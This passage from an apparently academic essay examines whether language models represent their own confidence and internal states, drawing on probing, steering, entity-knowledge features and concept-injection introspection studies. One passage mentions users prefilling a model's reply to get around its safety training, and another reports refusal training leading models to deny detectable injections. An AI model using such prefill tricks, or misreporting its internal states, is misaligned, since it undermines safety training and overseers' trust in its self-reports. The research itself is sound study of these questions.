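The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's first-phase activations at the colon before its answer. At layer 37, the probes explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. Most of the variance explained in each measure was not shared with the other. Adding the activations to calibrated confidence as a predictor increased the explained variance in verbal confidence by 27 percentage points, and adding them to verbal confidence increased the explained variance in calibrated confidence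 by 45 points. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a single, richer representation. The probe results are equally compatible with two separate states at the same position. If a state is a contribution that one component writes and another reads, then two directions in the residual stream count as one state only if a consumer needs both.

### Whether one state has both consumers

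For one state to have two consumers, a report and a decision must both respond to the same contribution to the stream, and each must do its job because of what that contribution corresponds to. It is tempting to combine the two studies and say that this is what they found. But stated confidence depended on the newline after the answer, whereas the abstention experiments steered the colon before it. In the first study, interventions at the colon before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. A probe there can predict what the model will later state, but the report may not use that information. (The tasks also differed, since the first study mainly used trivia questions with no list of possible answers.)

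A third study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), offers a better candidate. The researchers showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the newline's state at layer 30 recovered 74% of this ability. Removing only the newline's state did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. At layer 27, removing both states reduced it more than removing only the last token's state.

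The newline comes before the model reads what it has to do. If the preceding text is the same, the model's state at the newline must therefore be the same whether the next request is for a confidence rating or a verdict. The rating and the verdict both depend on that state, but it is a vector of 5,376 numbers, and they might depend on different directions in it. A direct test would apply the steering vector for stated confidence at the newline and check whether the verdicts also changed. The same vector could be tried with an offer to abstain after the answer.

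Suppose that it changed all three. The consumers would then use the state in different ways, but the same fact would explain their success. A report of 80% does its job if about 80% of such answers are right. For a decision to answer, let p be the probability that the answer is right, and suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and abstaining is worth 0. Answering is better than abstaining when

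p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > k/(1 + k)

GPT-4o's threshold of 77% would be ideal if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 times the reward for a right one. Changing this ratio, k, moves the threshold, but p is still the probability that the answer is right, as it is for the report. In Carruthers's theory, the second consumer matters because "red" and "seems red" can differ in truth: one can be true while the other is false. There is no such difference between the two uses of p, so the second consumer gives no reason to think the state has a second content.

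### The question, the answer or the state itself

A high value of the confidence state could represent at least three things: that the question is easy (and a low value that it is hard), that the answer is probably right, or that the state itself is reliable. These are usually true or false together. The table describes three situations in which they are not, and gives the value that would be accurate under each interpretation.

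| Situation | "This question is easy" | "This answer is probably right" | "This state is reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, right answer, normal state | Low | High | High |
| Easy question, wrong answer, normal state | High | Low | High |
| Easy question, right answer, state altered by researchers | High | High | Low |

Under the success test, the state has the content whose column matches the values that help the consumer. A good confidence report needs the values high, low and high, which match the middle column.

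Researchers can easily mistake what a probe learns about questions for information about the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its errors by recognising history questions. The probe can also use the format, because guessing gets a question with two options right half the time. To estimate what a probe learns about the model, they take its accuracy and subtract the accuracy it could achieve using only the question. They find that existing methods for predicting errors rely heavily on the question.

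The newline state seems to contain information about the specific answer as well as the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues also gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not written, and it rejected them more reliably than its own mistakes, especially when they were implausible. If the state represented only the question's difficulty, a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question should have produced the same verdict. The state also contains some information about the question, or about the model's knowledge of it, since it predicted fairly well (AUROC 0.81–0.86) whether Gemma could correct a wrong answer supplied by the researchers. That presumably depends much more on whether Gemma knows the right answer than on which wrong answer it was given.

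The same experiment is evidence against interpreting the state as "*my* answer is probably right". The model could assess an answer it had not produced, so the state may represent only how well an answer fits a question. For a similar reason, Seo and colleagues restrict their work to predictions made before the model answers. Judging an answer that has already been written is partly reading comprehension.

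The state behind abstention is harder to interpret. It cannot simply mean that the question is hard, because probes found almost no information about confidence at the end of the question, before the model had read the options. It could mean "my answer is probably right", or it could mean "one of the options is clearly right", and the second is a fact about the question and its options together. Either would explain a successful decision, because the prompt told the model to abstain if no option was clearly correct. Researchers could separate these two meanings by offering two correct options, so that the model's answer would very likely be right but no single option would stand out.

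That leaves the possibility that a confidence state is about itself. Suppose the model answers correctly and would have reported 90% confidence, but swapping in a different newline state lowers the report to 40%. This shows that the report depends on the state, which is good evidence for the use test. But the report is now worse, because the answer is as likely to be right as it was before. If the consumer's job were to report the strength of the state, 40% would be an improvement. The prompt asked how likely the answer was to be correct, so the strength of the state helps only when it correlates with correctness. Its role is mediated, like that of brightness for Shea's robot.

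A state could still include a sign of its own reliability. Suppose c is the confidence it indicates, b is the model's usual accuracy and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a consumer gives the state:

stated confidence = wc + (1 − w)b

With c = 0.2 and b = 0.77, a consumer that relied only on the state would report 20%, while one that gave it a weight of 0.25 would report 63%. The swaps could not reveal the second kind of consumer, because each replacement state came from an ordinary trial and would have brought any sign of reliability with it, leaving no reason to discount it.

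A better experiment would add random errors to the confidence state on half of the training trials, add a faint mark elsewhere in the same vector on those trials, and reward accurate reports of whether the answer is right. The consumer would do best by giving marked states less weight. After training, the researchers could independently vary the difficulty of the question, the correctness of the answer and the errors in the state. The most important trials would combine the mark with a state that has no added errors. If the report moved toward 77% on those trials, the state would be misrepresenting its own reliability, which no confidence state has yet been shown to do. The researchers would also have to check that the consumer read the mark and the confidence together, since a separate warning signal would fail the same-state test.

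Even giving the newline state the content "this answer is probably right" assumes that the reports came to use that state during training because doing so made earlier reports more accurate. Predicting text does not directly reward a model for accurate confidence, though later training on human preferences may. None of the three studies followed a model through training, so they can't show that this happened.

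### Known and unknown names

The evidence about training is better for another state that affects whether a model answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

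Adding the unknown-name feature to the chat version of the smaller model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions, and could make it decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist. These interventions were very strong. The added vectors were about twice as long as the whole residual stream vector, whereas the main steering experiments on stated confidence used at most 15% of its length. Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that no component could write the unknown-name feature, and the model then declined far less often, which is better evidence that it normally uses the feature.

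The unknown-name feature has a second consumer, a set of attention heads that retrieve facts about a name by attending to it. Adding the feature made these heads attend to the name less. Adding it had only a slight effect when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew the name. So a state that strongly influences whether a model answers may contribute little to what the model reports about its own knowledge.

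Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A review of the paper explains that the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names inhibit the refusal. This can fail when a name is familiar but the model has few facts about the person. The review gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the answer.

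Such errors help to determine the content. The feature seems to respond more to familiarity than to knowledge, so on Neander's view it might represent only that the name is familiar. On a consumer-based theory, its content depends on what makes declining or answering successful, which is whether the model has the relevant facts. On that view, the feature is false when it is active for a familiar name that the model knows little about. Gemma's developers tried to reduce invented answers by including training examples that encouraged it to decline. The features existed before this training, which suggests that the training taught the model to use them for a new purpose. A teleosemantic theory requires this kind of history.

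The content is also partly about the network. A person's fame is a fact about the world, but a model needs to decline when it lacks the facts, however famous the person is. The features for unknown names were more often active on songs released after the models' training data ended, which fits this interpretation, though most of those songs may also be obscure. By contrast, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, describes a separate representation that tracks whether a question has an answer at all, which is a property of the question. The post reports that this representation is distinct from the model's tendency to abstain.

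However, a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, while the known-name feature is a temporary pattern of activity. If researchers deleted everything a model had learned about Michael Jordan but left the feature as active as before, it would wrongly indicate that the model knew about him, even though its strength, direction and origin had not changed. The feature therefore represents the model's stored knowledge rather than itself.

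## Features that detect an injected concept

A model that declines to answer about an unknown name is using information about what its weights contain. Researchers can look for self-representation more directly by altering a model's temporary state and asking the model whether anything has changed. In concept injection, they add a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations. Some models then report an "injected thought" and sometimes name the right concept. The text is the same with or without the injection, so an accurate report must depend on the altered state in some way.

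### Lindsey's experiments

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method with Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

v = h_bread − h_average

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model processed the question and generated its answer, Lindsey added αv to the residual stream h at one layer, where α sets the injection strength.

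A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through its layers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported a thought. Many failures still showed the vector's influence. In one trial with an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

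Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

1. Accuracy: the report is true.
2. Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. Internality: this influence does not pass through words the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state before reporting it, and does not simply translate it into words.

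The fourth criterion is the hardest to establish. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they make the word "love" more likely. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word is now likely. This explanation is less plausible when researchers ask whether there is an injected thought, because a vector for "love" has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey regards success on this question as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation but accepts that the experiments do not demonstrate one.

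### Detecting a thought and naming it

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with 100 trials per concept. They measured detection (reporting an injected thought) separately from identification (naming the concept). To test identification alone, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model name the concept.

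The model detected 38% of the injections on average. It reported nothing on trials without an injection, at least when the prompt numbered them from 1 to 10. For some reason, calling the trial "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples. The detection rate was 100% for garlic and 97% for trees, but zero for silk, irony and 61 other concepts.

Detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while identification improved towards the last layers. This makes sense, since adding a "bread" direction near the output tends to produce the word "bread" whether or not anything has detected the injection.

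Other models also seem to detect injections with little information about what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, injected 821 concepts into two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen reported a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after an average of up to 43 words. Stopping the injection before the reply began barely changed Qwen's detection rate, but at later injection layers it made Qwen mention the correct concept much less often.

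A model's answer can still contain some information about the concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a helpful prompt, the model's choice of concept carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected one. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

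### Carriers and gates

To find which components matter for detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each later attention layer and MLP with its average from clean runs. Replacing the attention outputs made little difference, and no single head seemed critical, although Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, have since found small groups of heads that affect such reports. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when Macar and colleagues copied it from an injected run into a clean one.

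They then used transcoders to divide the MLPs into features, and scored each feature by how much it favoured "Yes" over "No":

score = a × d · (o_Yes − o_No)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is the direction it writes, and o_Yes and o_No are the columns of the output matrix for the two words. The researchers called the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates". In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate is active just before emphatic negatives, as in "say no" or "a resounding NO". In the experiment, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector.

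A single feature could not easily compute this from the injected vector, because a feature usually responds to activity in one direction and not in the opposite direction. Features that Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers provide the missing step. They are most common in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection strengthens in a direction it responds to, and its output reduces the gates' activity.

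A toy version needs two carriers. Let s be the strength of an injection along some direction, which is negative if researchers subtract the vector:

c₁ = max(0, s), c₂ = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

With no injection, the gate's activity is 10, and the model outputs "No". When s is either 4 or −4, the activity falls to 2, and the model can output "Yes". The real network has hundreds of thousands of carriers. Some are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of tone in informal writing.

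The interventions support this account. Macar and colleagues "ablated" a feature by resetting it to its value in a clean run. Ablating a gate therefore turns it back on, which is why the model then detects injected concepts less often.

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reset the gates to their clean values during an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' injected values into a clean run | Detection rises to at most 25.1% |
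| Reset about 441,000 carriers during an injection | Detection falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Copy the carriers' injected values into a clean run | Detection rises to about 10.5% |
| Reset the carriers and measure the top gate | Its activation roughly doubles, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 |
| Reset the 200 features that most favour "Yes" | Little change in detection |

The researchers chose the gates for favouring "No", so their effect on the answer is unsurprising. It is more informative that injections suppress the gates through the carriers. However, the top gate's activity correlates only weakly with whether the model detects an injection (r = −0.23), so much of the mechanism must lie elsewhere. Resetting the gates also reduced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so most of the information about the concept reaches the output by other routes.

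### What preference training adds

If training gives a consumer its function, it matters when in training the gates develop. The base version of Gemma, which has learned only to predict text, reported an injected thought on about 40% of injected trials and 42% of clean ones. It often answered "Yes", but its answers were unrelated to the injection. Lindsey likewise found that no base model's rate of correct reports exceeded its rate of false ones. The top gate's characteristic response to injection was also much weaker in base Gemma.

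Macar and colleagues looked for the change in OLMo 3.1 32B, a model with public copies from each stage of training. Imitating example replies did not produce the ability. It first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

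where π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, π₀ gives the same probabilities before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

When the researchers repeated this stage with 5,000 pairs, the detection rate exceeded the false-report rate by 14.4 percentage points. The difference was only 0.6 points when they chose the preferred reply in each pair at random, and −13.5 points when they trained the model to imitate only the preferred replies. The subject of the pairs mattered much less. The difference was 7.8 points with mathematics alone and 14.9 with multilingual text alone.

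This loss does not reward a model for describing its activations correctly, and pairs about mathematics presumably never require it to describe them. The training also included no injections. So detecting an injection cannot be the function that preference training gave the gates, even if they now help to do it. Their effect on ordinary answers suggests the simpler function of making the model say "No" when it lacks grounds for saying "Yes". This is only a plausible guess, because Macar and colleagues did not work out why contrasting two replies produces the gates.

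Training models to refuse requests also seems to make them deny some injections they could otherwise report. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in their model's middle layers that weakened before the output. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection was possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

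### A general push towards "Yes"

The injected vector might just make "Yes" more likely in answer to any question. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found evidence of this in Mistral 22B, where injections shifted the model's scores about as much for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

Lindsey had tested for this by injecting the same vectors while Claude answered unrelated questions that it normally answers "No". The injections did not produce more "Yes" answers, but counting answers could miss a real increase in the probability of "Yes". Adding 3 to the logit for "Yes" raises its probability from 27% to 88% when the model is undecided, but only from 0.01% to 0.2% when the model is very confident in "No".

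Lederman and Mahowald dealt with this by estimating the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at each layer. On unrelated questions, injection mostly made "Yes" less likely relative to "No". On the question about injected thoughts, it often made "Yes" 10 to 1,000 times as likely relative to "No" in the middle layers, even on trials where the model answered "No". They also asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, using the same wording about trials and controls. Qwen always said no without an injection but said yes on up to 16% of trials with one, compared with 30–60% for the real question. So a push towards "Yes" on strange questions may well explain some of the reports, but probably not most of them.

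Macar and colleagues also argue geometrically that detection does not require a large positive value along a single direction d that favours "Yes". If it did, at most one of the differences A − B and B − A between two concepts could trigger a report, because (A − B) · d is the negative of (B − A) · d. In 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both differences triggered a report.

This rules out a single "Yes" direction, but not another version of the objection. The gates are active before negatives in all sorts of text, so an injection might weaken a general "No". That would change the answer only where little else supports "No", as with a question about injected thoughts, which the text does not settle. Researchers could test this by copying the suppressed gates into a clean run and asking another question the text does not settle, such as whether the user has a coin in their pocket.

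### Unusual text and unusual states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that success at detecting an injected concept may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials where they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations.

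Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. The researchers then offered the models three answers: an altered prompt, altered activations, or neither. Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found the gates, largely reproduced Lindsey's result when offered two answers but not when offered three.

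Macar and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe the circuit as an anomaly detector. A state can represent that another state is unusual without representing its cause, and Singh and colleagues allow that a genuine monitor might carry no information about the origin of what it monitors. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a representation of "someone altered my activations" than against one of "this state is out of place".

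It is still some evidence against the second content. If a prompt tells a model to be obsessed with sushi, strong activity for sushi is not out of place, so a detector of misfit should not activate. Yet the models often reported an injection. They may have been responding to the wording of the prompt, which does describe something like an implanted thought, without the gates being involved. Measuring the gates on these prompts would test this explanation.

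Lederman and Mahowald examined a more specific rival explanation, probability matching. A model with an injected "bread" vector assigns higher probability to text about bread and lower probability to an ordinary prompt. It could infer from the low probability that someone has tampered with it, much as a person might infer that they are drunk because the room is spinning.

To test this, they showed the injected model a conversation with another model, whose only reply was "Ok", and asked whether that model had received an injection. If injected models judge only how odd the prompt looks, they should report an injection in the other model about as often as in themselves. The injected models did report one in the other model fairly often, although they had no evidence about it, so inference or bias explains some of the reports. But when the injection was in Qwen's early layers, Qwen reported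 an injection in itself up to 51 percentage points more often than in the other model.

Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states, but have since become less confident. The prompt about another model was much longer than the original. When they wrote an equally long prompt that asked the model about itself, it reported injections roughly as rarely as it had for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

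Another of their results is harder for probability matching to explain. When they put an incongruous mention of a concept into the prompt and injected nothing, the models sometimes said that another model had received an injection, but never said that they themselves had. The location of the carriers also counts against probability matching, though less strongly. Carriers are most common at layer 38, one layer after the injection, which leaves little room for a comparison between the text and the model's altered expectations. The gates come late enough to receive the result of such a comparison, so they could be responding to it as well as to the carriers.

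### Whether the report goes through the state

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raised a different worry in 2025, which they call causal bypassing. As Macar and colleagues explain it, an intervention might cause an accurate report without acting through the state being reported. Tang and colleagues found a related bypass in their neuron experiments.

Morris and Plunkett nevertheless consider detection the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. The circuit in Gemma strengthens this reply by showing much of the missing route, from the injected vector through the carriers to the gates and the answer. Identification is much weaker evidence, since the "bread" vector can produce the word "bread" directly.

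Even a report that depends on the injected state might not involve a representation of it. Singh and colleagues imagine that injections lengthen the activation vector, and that a feature sensitive to length makes the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. These reports would be reliable and would depend on the state, but calling the feature a representation of the state would add nothing to the explanation. Gemma probably doesn't use length, because concepts with longer vectors were slightly harder to detect. But the gates, too, might produce reliable reports without representing the state, which is similar to Butlin's point about vasopressin.

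### What the gates respond to

The injected state does well on the information and use tests if the property being tested is the state's strength. The carriers respond to this strength, and changing it while holding the text fixed changes the carriers, the gates and the answer.

Being out of place is a different property because it depends on both the state and its context, so a consumer that used it would need information about both. Silk and garlic are equally irrelevant to a conversation about an interpretability experiment, yet the model always detected garlic and never detected silk. Much of the variation in detection rates depends on the direction of the vector. A single direction, which in other text roughly separates factual statements from uncertain ones, accounts for 31% of the variation. So the gates seem to respond to the effects of certain kinds of activity, and this activity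 is often out of place in the experiment because the researchers put it there.

A direct test would compare a conversation about granite with one about something else, adjusting the injection so that total granite activity was the same in both. The gates' activity should fall only in the second conversation if they respond to misfit, but in both if they respond to the amount of granite activity.

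The success test is harder to pass. In the experiment, "Yes" is correct when there is an injection, and no fact about the text could explain the model's success. But on a teleosemantic theory, the successes that matter are those that shaped the consumer, and none of them involved injections. Suppose the carriers' usual job is to indicate that something in the conversation supports a positive answer. An injection then sets them off falsely, as a lead pellet sets off the frog's signal. The resulting "Yes" happens to be true because the researchers asked about injections.

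Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector, added to one layer's MLP output, on the task itself. The training rewarded "Yes" with the right concept on injected trials and "No" on clean ones. Detection rose by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false reports. Because this training rewarded a match between report and state, a self-directed function is much more plausible here. But the vector seems mainly to have made the model more likely to report what it could already detect, and the gates played a smaller part in the result.

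### A job outside the experiment

Lindsey points out that a mechanism for detecting injections must have developed for some other purpose, and suggests that models might use a similar one when users write part of their reply for them. Users sometimes do this to get around a model's safety training, and developers train models to resist it. Recognising words it had not chosen would help a model do so.

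Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated reply such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. The model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and to invent a reason for it, if Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" while it read the sentence. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check the reply against its own earlier state.

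This consumer has a plausible function in normal use, but it may not be what detects injected thoughts. In Opus 4.1, it was most sensitive to injections just past the middle layer, while detection was best about two-thirds of the way through. It is also unclear what the earlier state represents. With "bread" injected, the model might actually have been about to say "bread". Accepting the word is then correct if the consumer's function is to check what the model was going to say, but a mistake if its function is to recognise words that someone else wrote. The second function is the one that helps a model resist manipulation. With either function, success depends on a fact about the model's replies, not on a property of the earlier state.

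The circuit in Gemma also does poorly on the same-state test. When Macar and colleagues reset the carriers and left the injected vector in place, the top gate became much more active again. The gate's response therefore depends on the carriers, which are separate states downstream of the injected one. If anything in this circuit represents that the injected state is out of place, it is the carriers together or the suppressed gates. Such a result would fit Lindsey's fourth criterion, which requires a representation of the state being reported, and Singh and colleagues also look for a second-order representation. A separate state of this kind would support a claim of introspection, but as a higher-order state it would not make the injected state a representation of itself.

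## Attention heads that report where a concept was injected

A general push towards "Yes" can make a model appear to detect an injected concept, but it carries no information about where the injection was. Zou and colleagues therefore asked models to name the position of an injection, and traced the answers to small groups of attention heads. Heads are a natural place to look for consumers in this task because only attention carries information from one position to another.

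### Ten positions and an answer

The prompt lists ten candidate words, each with a label such as "TOKEN 5". Zou and colleagues add a concept vector to the model's state at one of these words, or at none of them, and leave the text unchanged. The model must answer with a label or "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model cannot infer an injection from its own earlier output.

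| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, with an injection | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| "None", without an injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| Right position, with a random direction injected | 1% | 7% | 0% |

The first two rows are averages over six sets of labels (digits, letters and number words, each in order or shuffled). Random guessing among the ten positions would score 10%. The models also gave false positives on clean prompts, where nothing had been injected. Llama did this on 37% of them, and on 87% when the labels were shuffled digits, although each set had only 30 clean prompts.

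The scores with injections come from favourable conditions. For each model, Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best. The layer was 0 or 3, and the injected vector was three to six times as long as the state they added it to. They then searched the model's English vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located most accurately, and tested it on 100 of those with new candidate words.

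In one control, Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself into the list and injected nothing. The models picked it out at most 11% of the time, so the word's meaning doesn't explain their success. They might have done better if the prompt had asked for an odd word. In another control, the researchers injected random directions of the same length, and the models almost never located them. The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to what was injected, not just to any disturbance.

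That conclusion is a little too strong, because the researchers had selected the concepts, but not the random directions, for success. Some concepts that only just made a shortlist of 3,000 are a fairer comparison. Qwen located these 1.7% of the time, hardly more often than it located random directions. The difference was clearer in Llama (21% against 7%) and Gemma (18% against 0%).

Models can also locate random disturbances in easier tasks. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked eight models which it was. All reached about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%. They still answered easy questions about the sentences' content correctly, so they were not simply drawn to the disturbed sentence. But this task had only two options, and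 the noise affected whole sentences at every layer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a base version of OLMo 3 32B choose among nine sentences after an injection at layer 6. It was right 43% of the time with concepts and 33% with random directions. So injections seem easier to locate when they are concepts, but models can sometimes locate random ones too.

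### Heads for whether and heads for which

Zou and colleagues first examined the model's state at the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer. In the middle layers, states that would lead the model to name a position began to separate from states that would lead it to answer "none". Somewhat later, within a single layer, the states formed ten clusters, one for each injected position. The researchers therefore searched the middle layers for heads that affect whether the model names a position, and later layers for heads that affect which one it names.

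They called the first group gate heads. To find them, they started with a clean run and replaced the outputs of some heads with their values from an injected run:

z = z_clean + m(z_injected − z_clean)

Here z is a head's output, and m is 1 if the head is in the group and 0 if it is not. They trained the choice of 32 heads to minimise

L = −log σ(d)

where d is approximately the highest score among the ten labels minus the score for "none", and σ converts d to a number between 0 and 1. A second search found 32 heads whose clean outputs made an injected run answer "none". The two groups share 16 to 18 heads, and each contains only 3–4% of the model's heads.

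The search rewarded heads for changing the answer, so that effect is expected. The same heads also changed the answer for new concepts and for five sets of labels that the search had not used, which is more informative. Random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

The researchers found the second group, the router heads, by taking an injected run and replacing one head's output at a time with its value from a clean run. Most replacements made almost no difference. The largest drops in accuracy came from replacing one head in Llama and two in each of the other models, all in the layer where the ten clusters appeared. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to a different entry in the list, the answer moved to that entry on 63% of trials in Qwen and 70% in Llama. In Gemma, it moved on only 36% and stayed at the original position on 28%.

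The most revealing experiment gave the two groups of heads conflicting information. The researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position (say, 2) and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another (say, 7), then put both into a clean run. If both groups determined the reported position, the model should often have answered "2".

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
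|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the router heads ("7") | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Answer follows the gate heads ("2") | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Average for each of the other eight positions | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Most of the remaining answers in Qwen and Gemma were "none". "2" was slightly more common than an uninvolved position, so the gate heads in those two models may carry a little information about position. In Llama, "2" was not more common than an uninvolved position.

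The router heads' outputs had little effect without the gate heads. Copying only the router outputs into a clean run raised the rate of position reports from 11% to 14% in Qwen and from 37% to 43% in Llama, and slightly lowered it in Gemma. Copying only the gate outputs raised it to 36% in Qwen, 68% in Llama and 43% in Gemma. So location information can be present at the end of the prompt without the model reporting it.

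Zou and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, that the model represents its state as a state before reporting it. They argue that if the model translated the injection directly into a label, the router outputs should have been enough. But the gate heads might control whether the model chooses "none" in answer to any question. Researchers could test this by asking the model which of ten words is a fruit, with one fruit in the list, and replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from a list with no fruit. If the model then answered "none", the heads would probably have a general role in choosing answers rather than a special role in monitoring states.

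### Why some concepts are easier to locate

An injection can change a head's attention score s for a position by changing the head's query or the key there. With q as the query in the injected run and k_t as the clean key at position t, the change is

Δs_t = (Δk_t · q + k_t · Δq) / √d_h

where d_h is the dimension of the query. Removing the first term from the gate heads' scores reduced accuracy more than removing the second, so Zou and colleagues concentrated on how the query responds to changes in the keys.

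A large change in a key has no effect on this term if the change is at right angles to the query. Suppose two concepts each change a key by 10 units, one at 60 degrees to the query and the other at 84 degrees. Then 5 units of the first change count towards the score, but only about 1 unit of the second does.

The researchers compared concepts the models located well with those they located poorly. They split the changes in the attention keys into components and examined the largest. It was 8–22% larger for the well-located concepts, but its projection onto the query was 20–80% larger. The queries were almost the same length, so most of the difference in projection came from how closely the component aligned with the query. In Qwen, the score for the right entry rose by an average of 1.70 for well-located concepts and 0.32 for the others. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential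 of the score, so increases of that size multiply an entry's attention by about 5.5 and 1.4, relative to an entry whose score has not changed.

The heads' outputs showed a similar pattern. Removing the five largest components of the change in the values that the gate heads read cut accuracy on well-located concepts from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma. In Llama, accuracy fell only from 69% to 57%, so Llama probably relies heavily on other routes.

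Size could explain little of the differences between concepts because every injected vector had the same length relative to the state it changed. Size does matter when researchers vary it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The model was right up to 83% of the time, and generally did better when the strengths differed more.

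The alignment result is also a correlation, because Zou and colleagues did not directly change the angle between key and query. But it suggests that the gate heads respond to particular kinds of change, much as detection in Gemma 3 27B depends on the direction of the injected vector.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Hahami and colleagues also studied how widely information about an injection spreads. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences at layer 2, Llama identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time. With injections at layer 11 or later, its accuracy was no better than chance.

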